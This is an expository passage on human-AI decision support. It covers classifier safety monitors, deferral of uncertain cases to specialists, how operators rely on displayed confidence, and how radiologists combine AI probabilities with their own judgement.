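Chow's rule needs trustworthy probabilities, and a hospital that buys a classifier as a closed product may not get them. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents SPROUT, a monitor that wraps such a classifier and blocks outputs it predicts are wrong. The reasoning, which comes from safety engineering, is that the rest of a system can easily detect a missing output and react to it, whereas a wrong output looks just like a right one.

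SPROUT computes nine kinds of uncertainty measure for each case. Two of them, the highest probability and the entropy, come from the classifier's own output. Others check whether the input resembles the training data, or whether the classifier gives similar cases the same label. The rest compare its label with those of other classifiers. A random forest then uses these measures to determine whether to release the label. The researchers trained this forest on more than 13 million cases from 29 data sets, recording for each case whether the classifier had been wrong, and tested it on four others.

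Judging such a monitor requires two numbers, the share of errors it catches and the share of its rejections that were errors. In the best case, a logistic regression model for detecting network attacks was wrong on 22.63% of cases. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of its outputs and let no errors through, so nearly all the rejections were errors. With a decision tree on another set of network data, SPROUT caught only half the errors, and 60% of its rejections were errors. Rejecting the other, correct outputs lowered the share of cases that received a correct label from 85.2% to 80.2%.

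The larger test by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, covered 35 data sets and more than 20 classifiers, including neural networks for images. For one network that classifies photographs of food, the monitor reduced released errors from 16.7% of cases to 3.3%. It caught almost all errors on a standard set of small photographs, but few on images of flowers and facial expressions. The monitor made classification four to five times slower.

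The monitor depended most on comparing classifiers. In the image version, which replaces the random forest with another method built from decision trees, agreement with other networks had an importance of 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for the highest probability and 0.15 for entropy. Some of the best results may therefore come simply from stronger classifiers inside the monitor disagreeing with a weak one that is wrong. In those cases, a hospital might do better to use the stronger classifiers' answer than to reject the case. Because the monitor relies heavily on disagreement, it is also likely to miss errors that all the classifiers share. Khokhar and colleagues compared each classifier with and without the monitor, which doesn't show how much better the monitor is than a plain confidence cut-off that rejects the same number of cases. They didn't test it with operators.

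### What happens to the cases handed over

Abstaining helps only if someone can then do something useful with the case. Khokhar and colleagues point out that a car can brake when its pedestrian detector gives no answer, but an aircraft can't stop.

When a case is referred to a person, that person will probably be less accurate than usual, because people and machines tend to struggle with the same cases. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, participants who worked without help did worse on the cases for which the model's prediction sets were long. In Cino and colleagues' study, dermatologists were less than half as accurate on the skin images that all five networks misclassified as on easy ones. A hospital that plans referrals around its specialists' usual accuracy will badly overestimate the benefit of referral.

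What is hard for the model is not always hard for people. The model's accuracy at naming objects varied much more from class to class than people's did, and people were better than the model at recognising bandages, batteries and buckets. Giving people the classes in which they outperform the model should therefore work better than giving them whatever is hard for the model.

The message shown with a deferred case can also affect the operator's accuracy. Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife images that an AI system had deferred. People were more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. This is plausible because a low-confidence prediction is likely to be wrong and may still sway the operator. If the operator needs the system's evidence, the system could show its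 findings without the predicted label.

Reviewing rejected cases also takes time. If a system handles 1,000 scans a day and rejects 22.6% of them, as SPROUT did in its best case, a specialist has 226 scans to review each day. At three minutes per scan, the specialist can read 150 in seven and a half hours, so the backlog grows by 76 scans a day. If the specialist instead spends two minutes on each scan, the estimate of their accuracy no longer holds.

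The better response is to increase the deferral rule's penalty for using specialist time until the expected number of referrals fits the day. In practice, the hospital ranks the cases by how much expected harm a specialist would prevent per minute and works down the list. For the remaining 76 patients, the system can choose the action with the lowest expected loss, but each record should state that the case qualified for referral and didn't get one.

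Uncertain cases arrive together, so this planning should not be based on an average day. When Zhang and colleagues distorted their images, the median set size for hard images grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the distortion. A faulty scanner or a storm at sea could likewise make a system's predictions uncertain for nearly every case at once, just when its operators are busiest. Before deployment, developers should measure the rejection rate under such conditions and decide which cases the operators will drop.

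## How people rely on a displayed confidence score

When a system gives a label, the operator has to decide whether to follow it. Reliance is appropriate if the operator follows correct labels and rejects wrong ones. Nobody can do this perfectly, because the operator doesn't know at the time which labels are correct. A displayed confidence score can help only if it tends to be higher for correct labels than for wrong ones.

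### Measuring appropriate reliance

The cleanest experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice and for a final answer afterwards. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed judging reliance by two rates:

$$\text{switch rate} = P(\text{final answer right} \mid \text{first answer wrong, advice right})$$

$$\text{keep rate} = P(\text{final answer right} \mid \text{first answer right, advice wrong})$$

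Underreliance lowers the switch rate, and overreliance lowers the keep rate. Suppose an operator and a system each classify the same 100 cases into two classes. Both are right on 60, only the system is right on 20, only the operator is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. The operator is therefore right 70% of the time without advice, and the system is right 80% of the time. The table shows how four operators might respond to the system's advice.

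| Operator | Switches to right advice | Keeps a right answer against wrong advice | Final agreement with the system | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every label | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Usually tells good advice from bad | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 88% | 84% |
| Switches at random in 60% of disagreements | 12 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 88% | 76% |
| Yields mostly to bad advice | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 88% | 68% |

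The last three operators agree with the system equally often, but their accuracy ranges from 68% to 84%, so we can't judge from an agreement rate whether reliance was appropriate. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 people look for targets with an imperfect aid. Participants were more willing to comply with the aid when it was both presented as an expert and highly confident. Whether such compliance is good depends on how often the aid is right when it is confident.

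Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of what people do, because trust is a willingness to rely on a system, not actual reliance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that people may also follow wrong advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

People can also report more trust when they see the less useful display. In one of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people each answered ten logic questions from a law-school admission test. They had advice from an AI system that was wrong on four of the questions. People who saw the system's probability for each option rated their trust at 4.00 out of 5 and answered 47.0% of the questions correctly. Those who saw an expert's explanation rated their trust at 3.80 and answered 55.5% correctly.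 The difference in trust could be due to chance, but anyone who chose a display by these ratings would have chosen the one with lower accuracy.

### Pilots and soldiers

Some of the best evidence for displaying confidence comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a study in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence, updated continually.

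Pilots with the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, which matters because tail and wing stalls need roughly opposite responses. The participants were experienced, and the benefit appeared in their flying as well as in their opinions of the aid. Unlike pilots, however, radiologists usually don't find out soon afterwards whether their response was right.

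Soldiers face a harder version of the problem, because an identification aid can recognise friends but not enemies. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Without a reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on how people use such an aid in a simulated battlefield.

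The researchers couldn't sensibly ask for two answers in the middle of a firefight, so they compared each participant's willingness to shoot with the best possible level. Let r be the share of unanswered figures who are enemies, and let L be how many times more likely the figure's appearance is for an enemy than for a friend. With $c_{FP}$ as the loss from shooting a friend and $c_{FN}$ as the loss from sparing an enemy, the action threshold becomes

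$$L > \frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}$$

If 80% of unanswered figures are enemies and the two losses are equal, the best cut-off is 0.25. If shooting a friend is eight times as bad as the other error, the best cut-off rises to 2. A participant whose cut-off is higher than the best one gives too little weight to the lack of an answer and so underrelies on the aid, while a participant whose cut-off is lower overrelies on it.

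Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) reported the first experiment in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability from experience, but relied on it appropriately when told the true figure. Those who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but beliefs about reliability were only loosely related to reliance. In the second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and what its signal looked like affected trust but generally not reliance, which is another reason not to use one as a measure of the other.

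The third experiment, reported in full in *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011), displayed reliability during the task. It compared displays that combined identity and reliability with displays that separated them. Participants' reliance was closer to the best level with the combined displays. They also distinguished enemies from friends better when the symbol itself broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. A soldier glancing at a target probably has no time to check a separate reliability display.

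### Better-calibrated trust, the same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict incomes with an AI system's help. Displaying the system's confidence improved trust calibration, meaning people relied on the system more when it was more likely to be right. The joint decisions did not become more accurate.

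How much perfect reliance improves accuracy depends on how often the operator is right when the system is wrong. In the 100-case example, the system alone is 80% accurate. The operator is the only one right on ten cases, so perfect reliance would give 90% accuracy. If the operator were the only one right on two cases, perfect reliance would give only 82%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy likewise suggest that the benefit depends on whether people know enough that the system doesn't.

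Cohen and colleagues' experiment with visual puzzles fits this account. They assigned 100 people to five groups, and each person attempted ten hard puzzles. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time, while the AI system was right on six of the ten puzzles, so people could add little to its answers. The four groups with AI help were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. The group that also saw the system's probabilities scored highest, but with 20 people per group, its lead over those who saw only the predicted answer could easily be chance.

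Participants failed to use some of the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues later applied a rule to the same answers, accepting the system's answer if its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise keeping the participant's. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain came from accepting more of the system's right answers (95.0% instead of 75.8%), as the rule caught slightly fewer of the wrong ones. The researchers devised this comparison after the experiment, so the gain might be smaller with new participants.

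### Low confidence makes clinicians more cautious

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, on breast ultrasound images. In each round, the clinicians classified ten images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then saw the AI system's label, and in later rounds also saw its probability for each diagnosis. The system was right about 81% of the time. The researchers counted its confidence as high when its highest probability was at least 90%.

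The table compares images shown with a probability to images shown with only a label. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if showing the probability had no effect.

| Outcome | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a five-point scale | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement, on a five-point scale | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
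| Time per image | about 50% longer (p = 0.009) | about 5% shorter (p = 0.818) |

When the system showed low confidence, clinicians agreed with it less and took longer to diagnose, while high confidence had no clear effect on either. The display may not account for all of this caution. Rezaeian and colleagues showed the system's real probabilities instead of assigning them at random, so the low-confidence images were probably harder, and clinicians take longer over hard images anyway. The rounds also came in a fixed order, with the probabilities always shown after the plain labels.

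Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced accuracy, but their figures support this only weakly. They report that accuracy dropped by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). These p-values would make the second estimate about thirty times less precise than the first, although the two are about equally precise for every other outcome. Swapping the p-values makes the estimates about equally precise here too, so the p-values were probably reported in the wrong order. If so, accuracy fell on the low-confidence images, and nothing suggests that high confidence did harm. The experiment also couldn't have measured overreliance directly, because the clinicians gave no answer of their own before seeing the advice.

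### Experts who hardly used the confidence

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded teams' answers before and after they saw AI advice. The teams were nine groups drawn from 23 experienced players in quiz tournaments. On the questions where reliance could be measured, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer for points. Across 1,440 such decisions, teams were right 42.8% of the time before the advice and 81.7% after it.

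The displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave. Confidence was the reason for only about 2% of the revisions studied, far less often than the players' own knowledge or agreement between the two systems. When teams relied on confidence, they were right only about half the time.

The players may have been right to ignore the confidence scores. Different developers had built the AI systems, so 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. When people and systems disagreed, confidence was almost useless for choosing between them. In one game, a system interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the system for the rest of the game. The systems used older models such as GPT-4.1 and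 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may give better confidence scores.

The teams' own confidence mattered much more. Overall, teams stuck with a wrong answer in 3.9% of the cases where correct advice was available, but the rate was 1.1% for unsure teams and 16.9% for confident ones. Gor and colleagues' formula leaves out teams that switched from one wrong answer to another, so it understates how often teams failed to use correct advice. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have been misled.

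Warren and colleagues also found that people showed little interest in the machine's certainty. Their 208 participants each checked eight claims using an AI verdict, a percentage for its certainty and two source documents. Participants named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the system was certain or correct. In a pilot study with no time limit, people became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI system. The researchers then allowed five minutes per claim and asked participants whether they would use the AI verdict or do more research, instead of asking whether the claim was true. Operators who can inspect the evidence may therefore pay less attention to a confidence score than those who see only a label.

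### Learning to correct a miscalibrated system

If a system is overconfident, operators might learn to discount its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, who each saw 50 short animations of coloured dots. For each animation, an AI system stated which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants then judged whether the system was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only useful clue. After each judgement, participants learned whether they were correct and earned a cent if they were.

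The system was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment. In the standard version, confidence above 50% meant it was probably right. In the overconfident version, the best cut-off was about 75%, and in the underconfident version about 25%. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the system was probably wrong.

| Version | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
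| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard version. To explain how, Li and Steyvers assume that a person converts the displayed confidence c into a perceived probability v that the system is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

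Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the displayed confidence. This is the same curve as Platt scaling applied to log odds, except that a person adjusts it case by case. After each outcome g, which is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, the model updates both numbers in proportion to the surprise, g − v:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v) \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

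The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of each step, and they differ between right and wrong advice.

On average, participants started with baseline trust b = 0.60 and sensitivity w = 0.69, so they read a displayed 50% as 65% and a displayed 90% as 89%. If the overconfident system then gives a wrong answer at 90%, the surprise is −0.89. The average learning rates after an error in that version were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so a single confident error mostly lowers trust in the system as a whole. Baseline trust falls to 0.19 and sensitivity to 0.59, and the person will read the next 90% as 82%.

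After 50 trials with the overconfident system, participants' average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 and their sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. With these values, a person believes the system only when it displays more than about 66% confidence, up from about 30% at the start. The best cut-off was about 75%, so participants had made most of the correction.

In the reversed version, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning that their accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%. In each of the other versions, fewer than 15% failed. Successful learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. The others ended at almost exactly zero, so they had stopped treating it as a good sign but had not learned to treat it as a bad one. Li and Steyvers attribute the difference to learning rates for w, which were about 3 to 30 times as high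 among the successful learners. This is mostly a description of the difference, because they had already sorted participants by success.

### When the operator seldom learns the outcome

Li and Steyvers deliberately made the task easy to learn. Their settings imply that the overconfident system was right only about 26% of the time when it displayed 70%, but about 95% of the time when it displayed 80%, so participants needed to find just one sharp cut-off. Ordinary overconfidence is much harder to notice. A system that displays 90% but is right 80% of the time will make about 10 errors in 50 such cases, where a calibrated one would make about 5. A calibrated system would still make 10 or more errors by chance in about one of every 40 sets of 50 cases.

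Errors are also rarer outside the laboratory. Participants saw about 25 errors in their 50 trials. With a system that is right 95% of the time, operators would need about 500 cases to see that many, or about 5,000 if they learned the outcome of only one case in ten.

In the model, learning also cannot happen without g. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing outcomes would make learning harder. In medicine, whether an outcome is missing depends partly on the decision. If a radiologist follows a label of "tumour", a biopsy soon shows whether it was right. If the radiologist follows a label of "healthy" and the patient goes home, a mistake may stay hidden for a year or more. The radiologist can therefore learn to distrust the system's "tumour" labels after false alarms, but remain fully confident in its "healthy" labels even when it misses tumours.

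Operators who don't learn the outcomes of cases may rely on their own judgement, counting the system as right whenever it agrees with them. They then learn how often it agrees with them rather than how often it is correct, and they count shared errors as successes. A hospital can reduce the problem by collecting outcomes for a random sample of cases, including some labelled "healthy", and showing these outcomes to its radiologists next to the confidence displayed at the time.

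### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that displaying an inaccurate confidence can work better than displaying an accurate one. They used thousands of recorded responses to AI advice to predict how people revise their answers, then chose the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. This often meant displaying a higher confidence than the system's own, even when the system was well calibrated. In tests with hundreds of participants on four tasks, the altered confidence improved people's final answers.

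The argument is strongest where people give advice too little weight, as radiologists did in the experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). Suppose operators halve the log odds of every confidence score they see (w = 0.5 and b = 0 in Li and Steyvers' equation). They would read a displayed 90% (odds of 9 to 1) as 75% (3 to 1). For them to believe 90%, the display would have to show 98.8% (81 to 1).

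But this correction works only for people who discount by that amount. It will mislead an operator who takes the display literally. In the running example, the average of the three classifiers gave the patient a 0.77 probability of disease, just below the treatment threshold of 0.80. The same exaggeration would display this as 92%, and a doctor who believed that figure would give a toxic drug that, at 0.77, does more harm than good on average. At the start, Li and Steyvers' participants discounted only confidences above about 87% and read lower ones as higher than displayed. They had no opinions of their own to defend, which may explain why they differed from radiologists.

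People who learn the outcomes will also adapt. Baseline trust in Li and Steyvers' overconfident system fell sharply within 50 trials, so an exaggeration tuned to new users would soon be wrong for experienced ones. If the developers respond by exaggerating more, operators have more reason to discount the display. Where outcomes are rare, the exaggeration would keep working for longer, but any harm from it would also last longer because nobody would notice.

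Exaggeration can also increase overall harm even when it improves accuracy. Suppose it makes the operator in the 100-case example switch to correct advice in five more cases and give up a correct answer in three more. Accuracy rises by two percentage points. But if the three new errors are missed tumours, each at least twice as harmful as any of the five errors avoided, patients are worse off overall.

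Finally, a display that exaggerates confidence would fail any ordinary calibration check, and a hospital could not tell the intended overconfidence from a fault unless it also stored the original probabilities. Doctors who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to feel deceived. The combat experiments suggest a more honest remedy for underreliance, since telling participants the aid's true reliability brought their reliance close to the right level.

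## Combining the machine's confidence with the operator's own judgement

An operator who has examined a case usually has an opinion about it before looking at the display. The operator is therefore another source to be fused, which raises the same questions as fusing two classifiers, namely how reliable each source is and how much their evidence overlaps. But the operator does this fusion mentally, so developers can't set the weights.

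### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023). In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For each possible finding, the radiologist stated a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologist also saw an AI system's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI system, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

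Most participants (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The main results concern two broad findings, clouded areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Few of these findings have a definitive test, so the researchers used the average probability from five chest specialists as the standard and counted a finding as present if that average was above 50%.

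The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists when the specialists' verdict was the standard. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it gave the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. When the standard was instead the average reading of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists.

The table shows the average effects. Distances are absolute differences between probabilities, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

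| Outcome | With neither | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Distance from the specialists' verdict | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 seconds | +8 seconds |

Radiologists moved their probabilities almost a fifth of the way towards the AI's. But they came no closer to the specialists' verdict, and the change of +0.003 could easily be chance. Seeing the clinical history brought them about 4% closer, but the specialists had also seen it, which weakens the evidence that the history helped. The benefit disappeared when the radiologists were instead compared with other participants' readings made without the history.

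On average, the AI had little effect on radiologists' performance because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

The distance measure could create such a pattern because the absolute difference between a probability and the outcome rewards exaggeration. If 30% of certain patients have a finding, a radiologist who correctly moves from 5% to 30% raises the expected distance from 0.32 to 0.42. But this flaw probably doesn't explain the harm here, because radiologists also made more wrong follow-up decisions when the AI was uncertain, and the researchers calculated that an ideal reader would have improved even on the distance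 measure.

### Two errors in combining the evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist arrives at a final probability:

$$\ln(\text{final odds}) = b\,\ln(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d\,\ln(\text{own odds})$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader gives both sources full weight, so b = d = 1, and calculates the ratio among X-rays that look like this one to the radiologist. The ratio then measures only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading.

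In the best-fitting version, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI a weight of only 0.26, against 0.88 for their own judgement. They also used the likelihood ratio the AI's output would have on its own, as if the AI's reading and theirs were conditionally independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 9 on its own. If the two readings are independent, the final odds are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, or 97%. If the AI's output mostly reflects the same shadow the radiologist saw, its likelihood ratio given the radiologist's reading might be only 1.5. The final odds are then 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%. The output can even lower the odds if the AI usually gives much higher scores to X-rays the radiologist finds this suspicious.

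| New evidence from the AI | Right answer | Full weight, assuming independence | Estimated weights, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (no overlap) | 97% | 97% | 86% |
| 1.5 (large overlap) | 86% | 97% | 86% |
| 0.5 (evidence against) | 67% | 97% | 86% |

In the second row, the radiologist overestimates the new evidence but gives it too little weight, and the two errors cancel almost exactly. In the third row, the radiologist should become less sure but becomes surer.

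Underweighting the AI's output can't by itself cause harm if radiologists give their own judgement full weight. They would adjust their probabilities in the right direction but too little, so whenever they changed a decision, an ideal reader would have changed it too. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own can cause harm, and it explains why uncertain AI outputs did the most damage. The specialists found about 15% of these findings present, so if 30% of patients with a given AI output have the finding, that output alone is evidence for it. But it may well be evidence against the finding for a radiologist who already thinks it likely. In the experiment, radiologists who saw a middling AI output raised their probabilities on average, when an ideal reader would have lowered them.

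Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by how the AI's evidence on its own compared with the new evidence it really added.

| AI's evidence on its own | Share of readings | Observed change in distance | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than the new evidence | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

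The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero. The ideal reader's changes add up to −0.077, about a third of the original distance, so the AI's output contained useful information that the radiologists failed to extract.

The evidence that radiologists ignore overlap is stronger than the evidence that they favour their own judgement. After the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' own probabilities, the estimated weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's judgement. Both were below 1, but the preference for one's own judgement had nearly disappeared. The model that ignores overlap still fitted best, although every version fitted much worse than before. The researchers also considered whether fear of being sued made radiologists unwilling to lower a probability. That can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists did lower their probabilities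 when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

The AI's probabilities may have added to the problem because they were probably too high. They averaged about 31%, roughly twice the share of findings that the specialists judged present. A radiologist who gave them less than full weight was therefore partly right.

### Deciding who reads the case

The deferral rule described earlier compares the machine's expected loss with the person's. Agarwal and colleagues add a third option, in which the person decides after seeing the machine's output. For each AI probability, they asked which of the three options had the lowest expected cost, counting $10 for a radiologist's time. They treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, the median ratio implied by the radiologists' decisions.

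Having a radiologist read with the AI's output was seldom the best choice. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its output improved the radiologist's reading, but the AI alone did better and took none of the radiologist's time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, especially when they did not see its output. For clouded lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases and read most of those without seeing the AI's output.

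If readers were ideal, there would be no reason to hide the AI's output from them, and the only reason to leave them out would be to save time. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI alone would decide 21% of cases, because an ideal reader would reach the same decision.

This division of labour is harder to carry out than to calculate, because the analysis covers one finding at a time and a radiologist reads an X-ray for many at once. If the AI handles the lungs and a person must still check the ribs, the hospital saves little time. Radiologists would also soon realise that they receive only the cases on which the AI is unsure, so they would know something about its output even without seeing it. CheXpert is also an old model. A more accurate one would take over more cases, but radiologists could still misjudge how much its output adds to their own reading.

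Software could also combine the two estimates. The radiologist would enter a probability before seeing the AI's, and a formula would fuse them, as in stacking. Agarwal and colleagues used such a formula as a benchmark, and it ranked the right patient first in 88% of pairs, compared with 85% for the AI alone. The gain is modest, and radiologists who knew about the formula might exaggerate their probabilities to sway the result.

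### What training might change

The radiologists' training had already included the AI's accuracy figures and 50 example X-rays with its output, and the instructions stated that it used only the X-ray. Knowing that both readings came from the same image evidently wasn't enough to make them allow for the overlap.

More effort doesn't seem to help either. Participants who could win $120 for accurate probabilities may have moved further towards the AI than the others, but they came no closer to the specialists' verdict. The model predicts this. In the earlier example, where the AI's output added new evidence of only 1.5, training that raised the AI's weight to 1 and changed nothing else would move the radiologist from 86%, which is right, to 97%. The same objection applies to exaggerating the displayed confidence to make up for underweighting.

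Training should therefore probably start with the overlap between the radiologist's judgement and the AI's. Radiologists could practise on past cases that show how often a finding was present for each combination of their own probability and the AI's. They would see, for example, that a middling AI output is a reason for doubt when the X-ray looks highly suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test any such training and gave radiologists no feedback after each case, so we don't know how much they could learn.

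The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, about 48% of whom improved with it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data to find out who gained. Martin turned each probability into a yes or no and counted how often it matched the specialists' verdict across 15 findings. On this measure, accuracy rose slightly with the AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%.

Martin measured each radiologist's calibration as the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy without the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with a gap one standard deviation smaller gained 0.49 percentage points more from the AI (p = 0.026). Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 percentage points less (p = 0.005), probably because they had less room to improve. The calibration result makes sense because people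 who misjudge their own reliability can't know when to defer to the AI.

The association is fragile, though. It was strongest (0.81 points) among the 35 radiologists who always saw the AI on their second reading, where any benefit of a second look is mixed with the benefit of the AI. The cleanest comparison is among the 33 who read every patient under all four conditions, and there it was only 0.15 points and could easily be chance. It was also no longer significant when Martin measured calibration with the expected calibration error. Even if the association is real, it doesn't show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would make them better at using AI.

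### Calibrated confidence can still mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that the displayed probabilities may be the problem even when they are calibrated. They assume that a rational operator never becomes less willing to act when either their own confidence or the machine's goes up. They prove that in some situations no such operator can make the best decisions, even though the machine is perfectly calibrated and the operator's own confidence is informative.

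A machine can be calibrated overall but not within groups of patients. Here, the groups that matter depend on the doctor's own view. Suppose 600 patients fall into four groups.

| Machine's probability of disease | Doctor's own view | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | doubtful | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 30% | suspicious | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 70% | doubtful | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 70% | suspicious | 200 | 120 | 60% |

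The machine is calibrated, because 90 of the 300 patients given 30% are ill, as are 210 of the 300 given 70%. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since 53% of patients are ill when the doctor suspects disease, compared with 47% when the doctor doubts it. But among patients given 70%, illness is more common when the doctor doubts disease than when the doctor suspects it. This could happen if both the doctor and the machine mistake harmless scars for disease, while the machine also detects a faint texture that indicates disease but that doctors can't see. A 70% score would then often be due to a scar if the doctor also suspects disease, and usually due to the texture if the doctor doesn't.

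At the treatment threshold of 0.80, the doctor should treat only the third group. Each needless treatment counts as 4 units of harm and each miss as 1, so the total harm is 10 × 4 + 210 = 250. But a doctor who treats doubtful cases at 70% and leaves suspicious ones untreated acts against their own judgement. The best rule that avoids this is to treat nobody, with a total harm of 300.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the property that is missing here human-alignment. Let h be the operator's confidence that the patient is ill, before seeing the display, and b the machine's probability of illness. The machine is perfectly aligned with the operator if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

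$$P(\text{ill} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{ill} \mid h', b')$$

If the operator and the machine are both at least as confident of illness in one group of patients as in another, the first group must be ill at least as often as the second. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition, which in the table is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means calibrating the machine's confidence within each of many groups at once. Here, the groups are the levels of the operator's own confidence. The doctor records a view first, and the machine then displays 25%, 40%, 90% or 60%. A doctor who compares that number with the threshold will treat the right patients.

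With this remedy, the software does the combining, so the displayed number already includes the doctor's view. A doctor who mistakes it for a separate opinion will count that view twice. For example, if the doctor starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and the correct fused probability is 86% (about 6 to 1), multiplying the odds gives 24 to 1, or 96%. Multicalibration also requires enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence, and new cases when the staff change.

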